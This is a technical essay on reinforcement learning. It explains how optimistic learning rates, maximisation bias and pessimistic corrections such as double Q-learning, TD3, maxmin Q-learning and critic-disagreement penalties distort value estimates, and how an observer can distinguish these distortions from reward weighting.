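A trained agent may have both a curved reward and unequal learning rates. Bellini and colleagues give a procedure that recovers the ratio of the learning rates from choices, even when the observer doesn't know the utility curve. The procedure uses three fair coin tosses and one further bet.

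The experimenter first finds the sure amount that the agent values as much as a coin toss between +1 and −1. For the lopsided learner with linear utility, this is 0.5. The experimenter then finds the sure amounts that the agent values as much as a toss between +1 and 0.5, and a toss between 0.5 and −1. These are 0.875 and 0.125. Whatever the utility curve, the utility of the first amount lies exactly halfway between the utilities of the other two, because the coin toss distorts all three in the same way. Finally, the experimenter offers a gamble between 0.875 and 0.125 and varies the odds until the agent values it as much as a sure 0.5.

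An accurate agent reaches this point at a chance of 0.5 and an agent with rates of 3 to 1 reaches it at 0.25, however curved their rewards are. In general, the ratio of the rates is (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance at which the agent is indifferent. Bellini and colleagues also show that p must be the same for every pair of prizes, so the observer can repeat the procedure with other prizes to check whether unequal rates are the right explanation.

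This is the cleanest separation available for single gambles, but two other explanations give the same 0.25: Gul's kind of preference, and an accurate calculation based on the false belief that the odds of the better prize are three times their true value. To find each indifference point, an artificial agent must also learn a series of new gambles, and its estimates must settle for each one.

### When the estimate doesn't settle

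Many agents learn at a constant rate, so their estimates never stop moving. If the agent presses the button every time at p = 0.5, with a rate of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones, its estimate still averages 0.5 but fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.25. With rates ten times smaller, the standard deviation falls to about 0.08.

The wandering matters because a greedy agent stops trying the gamble once the gamble's estimated value falls below the sure 0.2. It then gets no new payments from the gamble to correct the estimate, so it always takes the sure payment from then on. An agent with an optimistic learning rule can therefore come to avoid a gamble that it would overvalue if it kept playing, and an observer of its final policy would call it cautious.

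The agent's estimates also depart from the expectile when payments change. Suppose a sure payment rises from 0 to 1 and the agent has the same rates of 0.3 and 0.1. After five trials, its estimate has reached 0.83. If the payment later drops from 1 back to 0, the estimate is still 0.59 after five trials. So sure payments get their correct value only if they stay constant for long enough. Someone who can watch the agent learn may be able to use this difference in speed, because an accurate learner with a single rate covers the same fraction of the gap in both directions, whatever its reward.

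### Rewards that arrive over several steps

In a longer task, a surprise can come from where the agent lands as well as from what it is paid. Shen and colleagues show that the estimates then converge to the solution of

E[g(r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a))] = 0

where g is the function that rescales the prediction error. Their proof applies to tables of values, under the same conditions as for ordinary Q-learning. The function g can be any increasing curve whose slope stays between two positive limits, of which the two-rate rule is the simplest case. They also fitted such a model to people's investment choices, where it did better than a model that transforms the reward.

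At each step, the agent takes an expectile of a quantity that already contains the next step's expectile, so the solution of this equation is not the expectile of the total reward. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) calls this solution a dynamic expectile and proves that an update of this type converges to it for a fixed policy.

The difference affects the agent's choices. Suppose an agent has learning rates of 3 to 1 for good and bad surprises, and a game gives it the total of two fair gambles of +1 or −1 at the end, without discounting. If the agent learns both results at once, it sees only a total of 2, 0 or −2 and values the game at 0.67. If it learns the first result before the second gamble takes place, it values its position at 1.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss, so it values the game at 1 at the start. Offered a sure 0.8 instead, it would refuse the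 first version of the game and play the second, although the payments and their probabilities are identical.

An accurate agent whose reward depends only on the final payment, through any utility curve, values both forms equally. Splitting the news into stages is therefore another way to tell biased updates from reward weighting, at least when the agent doesn't discount and its values have settled. An observer also can't use the ratio of the learning rates from one task alone to predict how much the agent will overvalue another, because that depends on the number of uncertain steps.

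### Optimism among agents that learn together

Deep learning researchers have used unequal rates mostly in cooperative tasks, where several agents learn at once and share a reward. The rates are meant to solve a problem called relative overgeneralisation, which Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*. An action may be excellent when the other agents choose actions that complement it, but early in training they don't, so the action looks bad and the agent abandons it.

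Suppose two agents each choose A or B. Both receive 10 if they both choose A, 6 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If one agent currently picks A 30% of the time, a standard learner in the other role values A at 3 and B at 4.2, so it chooses B. A learner whose learning rate is three times as high for good surprises as for bad ones values A at about 5.6 and B at 5.25, so it chooses A.

This is hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007 with a higher learning rate for good surprises than for bad ones. An older method, distributed Q-learning, ignores bad surprises completely. Zhao and colleagues note that it finds the best joint behaviour in deterministic environments. But in the ±1 gamble, its estimate would rise to 1 after enough wins and stay there, no matter how unlikely a win is.

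An accurate learner that counts a payment of 10 as 15 would also choose A, since it values A at 4.5. If the partner then learns to choose A every time, the payment is no longer random and the lopsided learner correctly values A at 10. It would then give up A for a guaranteed 12, but the learner that counts 10 as 15 would keep A because it counts other payments, including the 12, at face value. Here the lopsided learner's distortion fades as the partner becomes predictable, which is what the learner's designers want, while the reward weighting stays.

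Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that hysteretic learning and similar methods are heuristics without much theory behind them. They define optimism as an objective instead. The agent evaluates a joint policy by imagining better choices in its place, and pays a penalty that grows with the distance from the actual policy. For one standard measure of that distance, the value of a state becomes

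V(s) = (1/β) · log E[e^(β · Q(s, a))]

where the average runs over the actions that the current policy would take, and β sets the degree of optimism. As β approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average. Zhang and colleagues prove that evaluating a policy this way is the same as applying a risk-seeking measure to the random choice of actions. In the game above, taking the same kind of average over the partner's choices with β = 0.2 gives A about 5.4 and B about 4.8, so the agent again chooses A. In their experiments on cooperative benchmarks, agents trained with this objective coordinated better than both risk-neutral agents and agents trained with the heuristic methods.

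Hysteretic learning inflates the value of anything random, whether the randomness comes from a partner or from a coin. Zhang and colleagues' definition is optimistic about actions but averages over the environment's own randomness, so an agent that followed it exactly would switch to the ±1 gamble at 0.6, as an accurate agent would. This may not hold for an agent trained with their decentralised learning algorithm in a random environment, because the algorithm uses a formula that assumes no randomness in the environment.

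### Deep networks

In a deep Q-network, even a sure payment can produce surprises, because updates for other states change its estimated value. A higher learning rate for good surprises than for bad ones then pushes the estimate up. Zhao and colleagues report that such hysteretic updates can worsen the overestimation that deep Q-networks already show, and their experiments with a deep hysteretic agent in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, support this. The result that sure outcomes get their correct value therefore doesn't hold for deep agents.

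Zhao and colleagues' own method moves the asymmetry from the value estimates to the policy. In policy-gradient learning, the agent makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it does better than the agent's average in that state, and less likely if its advantage is negative. Their method changes this by setting negative advantages to zero, so a bad result never directly lowers an action's probability. A milder version multiplies negative advantages by a number between 0 and 1. The full version worked best in their tests, beating strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matching them on the other six.

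Zhao and colleagues also prove that the clipped update leaves an optimal policy unchanged. But the proof uses each action's average advantage, while a learning agent has only estimates based on individual outcomes, and they leave random rewards to future work. Suppose a policy nearly always takes the sure 0.2 and occasionally tries the ±1 gamble. A win then has an advantage of about 0.8 and a loss about −1.2. If the agent clips each outcome separately, only the wins count, and the policy shifts towards the gamble however small the chance of winning. The agent's choices could therefore look optimistic to an observer even if its value estimates were accurate.

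Kobayashi (2024), in *DROP*, replaces the two rates with a smooth curve. He worries that the abrupt change of rate at zero may make learning unstable, and derives a different update from a theory that treats control as a problem of probabilistic inference. In its optimistic form, the agent replaces the prediction error δ with

(e^(βδ) − 1) / β

where β is positive, so that good surprises count for more than bad ones of the same size and large good surprises count for much more. DROP trains a group of value estimators that range from optimistic to pessimistic, and improves the policy using the median of their transformed prediction errors. On simulated movement tasks it learned well, whereas the version with two rates did poorly, which Kobayashi attributes to pessimistic estimators that failed to converge.

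Kobayashi notes that his estimators may not learn expectiles. For a single gamble, an optimistic estimator instead learns the value at which the average transformed error is zero, v = (1/β) · log E[e^(βX)]. This is the certainty equivalent of an accurate agent with the exponential utility e^(βx). A greedy agent that acted on one such estimator would therefore make the same choice as that accurate agent between any two gambles, at any stakes. Shifting and scaling the payments can expose a learner with two constant rates, but it can't distinguish this smooth form of optimism from exponential utility.

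## Overestimation from taking the maximum of noisy values

Q-learning can overvalue an option even if it responds equally to good and bad surprises, because its update uses the maximum of noisy value estimates, which tends to be too high.

Suppose a state offers two actions, each worth 0. The agent's estimate for each action is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, so each estimate is right on average. If the errors are independent, the four combinations are equally likely. The higher estimate is +1 in three of them and −1 in the fourth, where both estimates are too low. Its average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so an agent that uses the higher estimate as the state's value overvalues the state by 0.5 on average.

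This is maximisation bias. Murphy states the general rule as an inequality:

E[max Xₐ] ≥ max E[Xₐ]

Here Xₐ is the noisy estimate for action a. The left side is the average of what the agent computes, and the right side is what it should compute. This effect is also called the optimizer's curse, because someone who picks the option with the best forecast should expect to be disappointed.

### What makes the bias larger

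The bias usually grows with the number of actions. If ten independent errors are each equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that the largest is negative is 1 in 1,024, because all ten must be negative. For independent, normally distributed errors and equally good actions, the maximum is too high on average by about 0.56 standard deviations with two actions, 1.42 with eight and 1.54 with ten.

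Thrun and Schwartz were the first to study this problem in Q-learning, in 1993. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, they assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, and found that m actions in the next state make the update's target too high by up to

γ · ε · (m − 1) / (m + 1)

With ε = 1 and γ close to 1, this limit is about 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. The bias reaches it when all the actions are equally good.

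Overestimation doesn't require the errors to be random or independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues considered m equally good actions whose errors add up to zero but aren't all zero. At least one error must then be positive, so the maximum is too high, and they proved that the excess is at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the average squared error. This minimum falls as m grows, but only a very particular set of errors reaches it.

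The bias is smaller when one action is clearly better than the others, because errors then rarely change which estimate is largest. If one of two actions is better by two standard deviations of the noise, the maximum is too high by only 0.05 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.56 when they are equally good. In simulations reported in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), the bias grew with the noise and shrank when the next actions differed widely in value.

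### How the bias spreads to earlier states

The error in an inflated maximum spreads backwards, just as value does. If a state's maximum is 1 too high, it can add an error of γ to the value of the action that leads to that state, γ² to the value of the action before that, and so on.

Each state along the way can add its own bias. Suppose every state has ten equally good actions, and each estimate varies around its average target with a standard deviation of 0.1. Taking the maximum then adds about 0.154 at every step, and the total bias in an action value settles at 0.154 × γ/(1 − γ). With the same noise, this is 1.4 for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 15 for 0.99.

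In this example the inflation is equal everywhere, so it doesn't change the agent's choices. It matters when some states have more actions or noisier estimates than others. Lee, Hu and He (2021), in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, point out that differences in the available actions can draw the agent towards the more inflated values.

### A branch with many noisy actions

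Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has a small example of this. The agent starts in state A. Going right ends the run with a reward of 0. Going left also gives a reward of 0 but leads to state B, where every action ends the run with a random reward that averages −0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1. Going left is therefore worth −0.1, so the agent should go right.

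Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, replicated the example with eight actions in B, a constant learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting. Their agent acted at random 10% of the time, so even with perfect estimates it would go left in 5% of runs. On average over 100,000 repetitions, Q-learning at first overestimated the value of going left. After 500 runs through the task, the agent still went left just under 10% of the time, nearly twice as often as it should have.

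In another replication, in *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020), Q-learning first went left much more often than right, then settled at going left about 5 percentage points more often than optimal. A rerun in *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) also found substantial overestimation. In a variant with more states, *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) reports a high probability of preferring left after a few runs.

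The agent's early preference for going left may come partly from its starting values. Waltz and Okhrin's agent began with every estimate at 0, slightly above the true value of −0.1. Until it had tried all eight actions in B, the maximum there couldn't fall below 0. But the starting values can't explain why the estimate for going left rose clearly above 0. It rose because some rewards in B were high by chance and the agent took the maximum of the resulting estimates.

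### The reward that would explain the same choices

The equivalent reward is easiest to calculate for a simpler agent that tries all eight actions in B equally often and averages the payments from each. After n tries of each action, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1/√n. On average, the agent then values going left at

−0.1 + 1.42/√n

An accurate agent that earned a bonus of 1.42/√n for going left, where n is the number of times it has tried each action, would value going left the same. After 25 tries of each action, the bonus is 0.28, so going left looks worth 0.18. The bonus is 0.14 after 100 tries and 0.07 after 400, which no longer makes up for the average loss of 0.1. It falls below that loss after about 200 tries of each action, or 1,600 visits to B. These figures are averages, and the bonus in any one run depends on the agent's luck.

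At any single moment, an observer can explain the agent's choices as a liking for B. But a reward function that adds a fixed bonus of 0.28 makes an accurate agent go left forever, while the Q-learner eventually turns right. To keep matching the Q-learner, the bonus has to shrink as the agent gathers data and grow with the noise in the rewards. If the standard deviation of the rewards doubles, the bonus doubles, and the Q-learner needs four times as many tries before it turns right.

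An exploration bonus, which rewards an agent for trying unfamiliar things, can shrink with experience at the same rate as maximisation bias. Van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing the two. An exploration bonus makes uncertain options attractive, including ones the agent has never tried, whereas maximisation bias appears only after updates have produced estimates that look reliable. An observer with the full learning history can therefore check whether the agent was attracted to B before it had received any reward there.

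Overestimation shows up in an agent's choices as an attraction to states with many similar, noisy actions. This attraction grows with the number of actions and the noise, and fades as the agent learns.

However, this fading depends on the learning rate. With a constant rate of 0.1, each estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.23. If the agent tried the eight actions equally often, it would value going left at about +0.23 on average and never lose its attraction to it. In the replication, the agent mostly took the action in B with the highest estimate, so it corrected the inflated estimates fastest. This probably explains why it ended up going left only 10% of the time.

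### Measurements on deep agents

Before van Hasselt and colleagues published their Atari experiments in 2016, nobody knew whether maximisation bias was common in practice. They found that DQN overestimated its values in all 49 games they tested, including the six already mentioned, though by varying amounts.

The effect on play also varied between games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply. In Pong, it played optimally despite a slight overestimate. When the same team changed the update so that one copy of the network chose the next action and an older copy estimated that action's value, learning became much more stable. They concluded that the overestimation had caused the instability.

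*Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022) tested how the learning rate, the discount factor and noise in the rewards affect the bias. One task was a 3 × 3 grid in which each step before the goal gave a reward of either −12 or +10. The correct value at the start was about 0.36, and ordinary Q-learning with a changing learning rate overestimated it by 14.4. A constant rate of 0.05 cut the error to about 0.1. Averaging the rewards before using them turned the overestimate into an underestimate of 1.4.

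Wagenbach and Sabatelli also trained a DQN on CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart and the rewards have no noise. With a discount factor of 0.999, the highest achievable value was about 181, and the network overestimated it by 1,459. With a discount factor of 0.97, the highest achievable value was about 34, and the overestimate was only 3.5. The two agents performed about equally well, so an observer who saw only their play could easily have missed an error of more than a thousand points. Lowering the discount factor also changes what the agent is trying to maximise, and Wagenbach and Sabatelli call their results preliminary.

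Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, measured how much overestimation remains when separate copies of the network choose and evaluate the next action, as in van Hasselt's modified DQN. They trained this agent on 57 Atari games, five times each, and compared its predictions with the discounted rewards it then collected. It still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge.

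Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to the two copies making similar mistakes, because one is an older version of the other. If both overrate the same action, the second copy doesn't correct the first. To test this, they varied how many layers two value functions shared. Those that shared the most layers generally overestimated the most, and completely separate networks often underestimated. On a subset of 11 games, training the two functions on separate data lowered the estimates further. The bias therefore depends on the network's architecture and on how the training data are used, neither of which an outside observer can see.

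When values are stored in a table and learning rates shrink suitably, the bias eventually disappears, but the deep agents in these measurements still had it at the end of training. Thrun and Schwartz had already given an example in which it leads to a worse policy however long the agent learns. If an agent's attraction to a noisy branch fades, that is evidence against a fixed reward for entering the branch, but a deep agent's attraction may also persist because of maximisation bias.

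### Adding copies of the same action

An observer who can change the environment can add copies of the actions in B, with the same odds and payments as the originals, instead of waiting for the attraction to fade. An accurate agent has no reason to value B more, because the copies offer nothing new. This is true whether its reward doubles gains, follows a curved utility or includes a fixed bonus for entering B.

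A tabular Q-learner keeps a separate estimate for each copy, so it has more chances to find one that is too high. If the number of visits to B stays the same, each action also gets fewer tries, which makes every estimate noisier. After 800 visits spread evenly over the actions, the simple averaging agent values going left at 0.04 with eight actions and 0.15 with 16. Going left stays attractive for about 5,000 visits with 16 actions, compared with 1,600 with eight.

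No published experiment seems to have counted how often a deep agent enters a branch with and without such copies. The closest is *Characterizing the Action-Generalization Gap in Deep Q-Learning* (Zhou, Asadi and colleagues, 2022), which gave DQN extra copies of every action in several simple control tasks and Atari games. It compared this DQN with a version that used information about which actions were identical to update all the copies together.

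In the simple tasks, DQN with five copies of each action took at most twice as long to learn as the informed version. Zhou and colleagues reason that learning about each copy separately would have taken about five times as long. DQN therefore transferred some of what it learned from one copy to the others. On Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, five copies made no noticeable difference, but with 50 copies DQN learned slowly and ended with a worse policy. The informed version performed as well with the larger action sets as with the original one.

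Zhou and colleagues suggest that maximisation bias or noisier updates to the network might explain why copies slow learning, but they test neither explanation. They measured performance but not value estimates or a preference for one branch over another.

Their finding also points to a problem with the test, because a network that transfers what it learns between copies probably transfers mistakes too. When the errors for different actions are correlated, they differ less from each other, so taking the maximum produces less overestimation. For normal errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair of actions, the bias is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it to about a third, and perfectly correlated errors produce no bias.

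In simulations with two normal variables, Waltz and Okhrin confirmed that correlation between the variables reduces the bias. Correlation between successive observations of the same variable had a stronger effect and increased the bias, because each observation adds less new information and the estimates stay noisy for longer. A deep agent can have both kinds of correlation, which makes it hard to predict how strongly it should respond to copies. An agent that doesn't respond may still have maximisation bias in its values.

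### Agents rewarded for varying their actions

An entropy bonus could also make an agent more attracted to a state after copies of the actions there are added, so the stronger attraction doesn't prove maximisation bias. Many deep agents receive this bonus, which is an extra reward for keeping their choices varied. A state with more actions gives them more room to vary, even if the actions all do the same thing.

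*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) illustrates this with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. An agent that cares only about varied actions takes each a third of the time, so it ends up in that state two thirds of the time. With the bonus, the value of a state also includes the entropy the agent can expect in later states, so the agent tends to move towards states where it will have many actions to choose from.

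In the Sutton and Barto example, an accurate agent whose entropy bonus has size λ assigns going left a value of −0.1 + λ · log m, where m is the number of actions in state B. With λ = 0.1 and eight actions, this value is 0.11, and the agent goes left 75% of the time. A softmax agent with the same temperature but no entropy bonus goes left 27% of the time. With sixteen actions, the value rises to 0.18. These numbers don't depend on the amount of data or the noise in the rewards.

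*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) shows in a small task that such an attraction can last to the end of training. Some actions led to a good state, where the agent could earn 1 but risked losing 20, and others led to a bad state, where it could only lose 1. Soft actor-critic, a common algorithm with an entropy bonus, settled on the actions that led to the bad state. Separate networks trained without the entropy term correctly gave higher values to the actions that led to the good state.

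The entropy bonus counts as reward here, because it is part of what the agent is trained to maximise. To tell it apart from maximisation bias, the observer can change the noise as well as the number of actions. The table gives the average value of going left for four agents. The averaging learner has maximisation bias, and the other three have accurate values but different rewards.

| Actions in B | Averaging learner | Gains count 1.8 times | Fixed bonus of 0.28 | Entropy bonus, λ = 0.1 |
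|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 noisy actions, 25 tries each | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 16 noisy actions, 25 tries each | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 8 noisy actions, 400 tries each | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 8 actions that always pay −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Only the averaging learner responds both to adding copies and to removing the noise. The agent with the entropy bonus responds only to the copies, and the agent that overweights gains responds only to removing the noise, so neither change alone identifies the averaging learner.

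The last row may be less clear for a deep agent, because its network can make errors even when every payment is certain, as DQN did on CartPole. The observer can then compare the effect of the copies at several levels of noise. An entropy bonus would increase the value by the same amount at every level, whereas maximisation bias would increase it more when the payments are noisier, unless the network's own errors are so large that payment noise hardly matters.

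## Corrections that push value estimates down

Maximisation bias arises because Q-learning uses the same noisy estimates to pick the best next action and to value it. Researchers have tried to remove the bias by valuing the action with a second estimate, or by using the lowest of several estimates. Both corrections can make an agent's values too low, so that its choices look cautious.

### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

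In 2010 van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed that the agent keep two tables of values, Q₁ and Q₂. After each step, it picks one table at random to update. If it picks Q₁, it finds the next action a′ with the highest value in Q₁ but takes that action's value from Q₂:

δ = r + γ · Q₂(s′, a′) − Q₁(s, a)

If it picks Q₂, the tables swap roles. They learn from different experiences, so when Q₁ overrates an action through luck, Q₂ usually doesn't.

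Van Hasselt proved that if both sets of estimates are independent and right on average, the resulting value is never too high on average. It is right on average when all the actions are equally good, because then it doesn't matter which one Q₁ picks. If Q₁ can pick a worse action by mistake, the value is too low on average. For example, suppose two actions are worth 0 and −1, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Q₁ picks the worse action a quarter of the time, so the state's value averages −0.25 instead of 0, whereas ordinary Q-learning would give an average of +0.25.

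Van Hasselt also tested Double Q-learning on roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing for a reward of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22 with one schedule of learning rates and more than $9 with another. A greedy agent with these values would never stop playing, and an observer might conclude that it loves gambling. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster and didn't underestimate them significantly. It did worse in the 3 × 3 grid of Wagenbach and Sabatelli, where it undervalued the start by more than 7 points.

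Double DQN, the version of double Q-learning for deep networks, picks the next action with the current network and estimates that action's value with an older copy of the network. The direction of its remaining bias depends on the task. Nagarajan and colleagues found that it still overestimated values in nearly every Atari game, but in Wagenbach and Sabatelli's CartPole experiment it underestimated the correct value of 181 by about 132.

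### Taking the lowest of several estimates

An agent that controls a robot joint can't compare every possible amount of force, so it usually has an actor, a network that outputs an action, and a critic that estimates action values. Training pushes the actor towards actions with high estimated values, including those whose values are overestimated. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) measured clear overestimation from this in two simulated walking tasks.

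They found that an older copy of the critic hardly helped, because the actor changes slowly and the copies stay too similar. Two separate actor-critic pairs worked better but still overestimated. Their algorithm, TD3, therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their values as the target for both:

target = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

The actor, which is trained only on Q₁, picks a′, and the target uses the lower of Q₁ and Q₂ for that action. The correction can therefore only lower the target or leave it unchanged, so the resulting value estimates can be too low. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this much less harmful than overestimation, because the actor avoids actions that look bad and so doesn't spread their low values. But an observer who sees only the agent's choices may mistake that avoidance for a preference.

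*Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to any number N of estimates. The agent takes the lowest of its N estimates for each next action, picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest, and uses that estimate as the action's value.

They also derived the bias for a next state with M equally good actions, assuming that the errors are independent and spread evenly between −τ and τ:

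bias = γ · τ · (1 − 2t)

t = 1/(1 + 1/N) × 2/(2 + 1/N) × … × M/(M + 1/N)

With one estimate, this is Thrun and Schwartz's limit for Q-learning. As the number of estimates, N, grows, the bias falls towards −γτ. The table gives the bias in units of γτ.

| Number of estimates | 2 actions in the next state | 8 actions in the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.78 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.40 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
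| 8 | −0.67 | −0.44 |

The same correction can leave one state overvalued and another undervalued. An agent with four estimates undervalues both kinds of state, but it undervalues the two-action state more, so it still favours states with many actions. Adding copies of actions can therefore reveal that an agent maximises over noisy values, but not whether those values are too high or too low.

The table assumes that τ stays the same as N grows. If the estimates share a fixed amount of data, each one is noisier and τ grows with the square root of N, so with eight estimates the bias is nearly three times as large as in the last row. When an agent stores its values in tables and the usual conditions hold, both double and maxmin Q-learning still converge to the correct values.

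### A noisy region that is good or bad

Lan and colleagues tested these learners on a variant of Sutton and Barto's example in which the eight noisy rewards on the left are spread evenly from 1 below their mean to 1 above it. In one version the mean is 0.1, so going left beats the reward of 0 on the right. In the other it is −0.1, so the agent should go right. (These means come from a figure caption. The main text gives 1 and −1, but with a mean of 1 no reward on the left could be negative.)

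When the noisy region was good, Q-learning found the best policy fastest because its inflated estimates kept it exploring there. Maxmin agents with two to eight estimates also moved towards the best policy. Double Q-learning undervalued the region and settled on a worse policy. When the region was bad, every agent learned to avoid it. Double Q-learning was fastest, followed by the maxmin agents with the most estimates.

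Van Hasselt's proof doesn't predict double Q-learning's failure, because the eight actions are equally good. But it assumes the estimates are right on average, which may not be true when the agent chooses which actions to try. An action with unlucky early rewards gets few further tries, so its estimate stays low. The same can happen to the left branch as a whole.

An observer who assumed the double Q-learner's values were correct would conclude that it weights losses more heavily than gains. In the good version, rewards on the left range from −0.9 to 1.1. Gains add about 0.30 to the average and losses subtract about 0.20, so an agent with accurate values avoids the left if losses count more than about 1.5 times as much as gains. In the bad version, the double Q-learner ends up making the same choices as an accurate agent with no reward weighting, so the observer would notice nothing unusual.

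### Standing too early in blackjack

Wagenbach and Sabatelli report a similar effect in blackjack. The player draws cards to get closer to 21 than the dealer, loses immediately by going over 21, and can stop, or "stand", at any time. Double Q-learning undervalued the game by 0.08 points per hand and did worse than the best strategy, which loses 0.045 per hand on average. Wagenbach and Sabatelli explain that agents with low estimates play defensively and stand when they should draw.

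This explanation is plausible because standing ends the player's decisions, so its estimated value depends only on actual results. Drawing usually leads to another decision, so its estimated value includes the value of the next hand, which double Q-learning tends to underestimate. But Wagenbach and Sabatelli report only rewards and value errors, not how often each agent drew. They also describe self-correcting Q-learning as playing defensively, although its values were only 0.001 too low.

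Suppose that in a blackjack hand, drawing has a 30% chance of winning, a 50% chance of going over 21 and a 20% chance of losing to the dealer, while standing wins 28% of the time and otherwise loses. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, drawing is worth −0.40 and standing −0.44. A learner that values standing correctly but undervalues drawing by 0.05 will therefore stand, even though drawing is better.

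Weighting losses more heavily doesn't explain this choice. Leaving aside ties and bonus payments, every hand ends in a win or a loss, so an accurate agent picks the action that wins more often, however much each result counts. The observer could instead infer a reward that depends on how the agent loses. If going over 21 counted −1.1 instead of −1, drawing would be worth −0.45 and an accurate agent would stand. A small penalty for each card drawn would also explain the choice. An observer who knew that the reward depended only on the payments could rule out both explanations and conclude that the agent's values were distorted.

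### Disagreement between critics as a penalty

The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them:

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

If two critics value an action at 7 and 4, their average is 5.5 and the penalty is 1.5, which leaves 4. An agent that compares these penalized values would prefer an action that both critics value at 5.

The minimum of two value estimates equals their average minus half the gap between them. Nauman and Cygan (2023), in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, point out that half the gap is also the standard deviation of the two estimates, so taking the minimum is one case of a general rule in which the agent subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation from the average. A larger multiple makes the agent more pessimistic, and adding the standard deviation instead makes it optimistic. Every update includes the penalty, so penalties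 for later steps add up, as maximisation bias does.

Nauman and Cygan treat the critics' estimates as the possible outcomes of a gamble, and argue that an agent that marks down actions on which its critics disagree is in effect risk-averse. Under a risk-averse exponential utility, the certainty equivalent of a gamble is approximately its mean minus a multiple of its variance. The agent would then be maximising expected utility, with uncertainty about values in place of uncertainty about payments.

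The match is loose, though, because their derivation gives a penalty proportional to the variance, while taking the minimum subtracts a standard deviation. If the gap between the critics doubles, the variance penalty quadruples and the standard deviation penalty only doubles. Doubling the stakes can again reveal exponential utility if the critics' errors double too.

### Ignorance and variable outcomes

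Penalizing disagreement between critics also differs from penalizing variable outcomes. Critics' estimates differ because the critics have too little data or have learned different things from it. With enough data, they can converge on a value of 0.1 for a gamble, even though each play still wins or loses about a point. Researchers call the uncertainty that more data can remove epistemic and the randomness that remains aleatoric.

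*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) proposes basing the pessimism on outcome noise instead. A single critic estimates the average of its update target and how much that target varies from one step to the next, measured as a standard deviation. The agent subtracts β times the standard deviation both when it updates its values and when it improves its policy.

The table compares three agents that initially refuse the same gamble. The first uses the lower of two critics' estimates, where each critic averages its own sample of payments from the gamble. The second accurately estimates the average payment and the noise, and applies Özalp's penalty with β = 0.11. The third has accurate values but multiplies losses by 1.25. Each number shows how much more the agent values the first option than the second, on average.

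| Choice | Lower of two critics | Penalty for outcome noise | Losses count 1.25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.1 or −0.9, against 0, after 25 tries | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| The same, after 400 tries | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| All raised by 1: 2.1 or 0.1, against 1, after 25 tries | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| A certain 0.1, against 0, with critics 0.3 apart | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

More data changes only the first agent's choice. Raising the payments changes only the third agent's choice, because no payment is then a loss. The last row shows that critic disagreement can make an agent avoid an option that has no risk.

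In practice, the first agent may never reach 400 tries, because once it refuses the gamble it gets no new data about it and its critics' estimates continue to differ. Researchers call this pessimistic underexploration. Someone who only watches the agent could mistake this for a lasting dislike of gambling, but making the agent try the gamble may remove the reluctance.

The two critics in TD3 can also agree and both be wrong, because they learn from the same stored experience and targets. The gap between their values doesn't show an error they share, so *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a minimum amount of uncertainty to its calculations even when two critics give nearly the same value.

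Özalp's penalty doesn't disappear with more data. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a plane that contained a danger zone, where it occasionally lost 10 points. He designed the rewards so that a risk-neutral agent would do best by going straight to its target. As β rose, the agents increasingly went around the zone, although he trained only one agent for each value of β.

Once such an agent has learned how noisy each step is, the penalty adds a fixed term to its updates, so in a single environment its choices match those of an accurate agent whose reward is reduced for noisy steps. As with unequal learning rates, the observer can still reveal results in stages to rule out a reward that depends only on the final payment. In the earlier game of two fair gambles of +1 or −1, the penalty is 1.41β if the agent learns both results at once and 2β if it learns them one after the other.

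### Pessimism that changes during training

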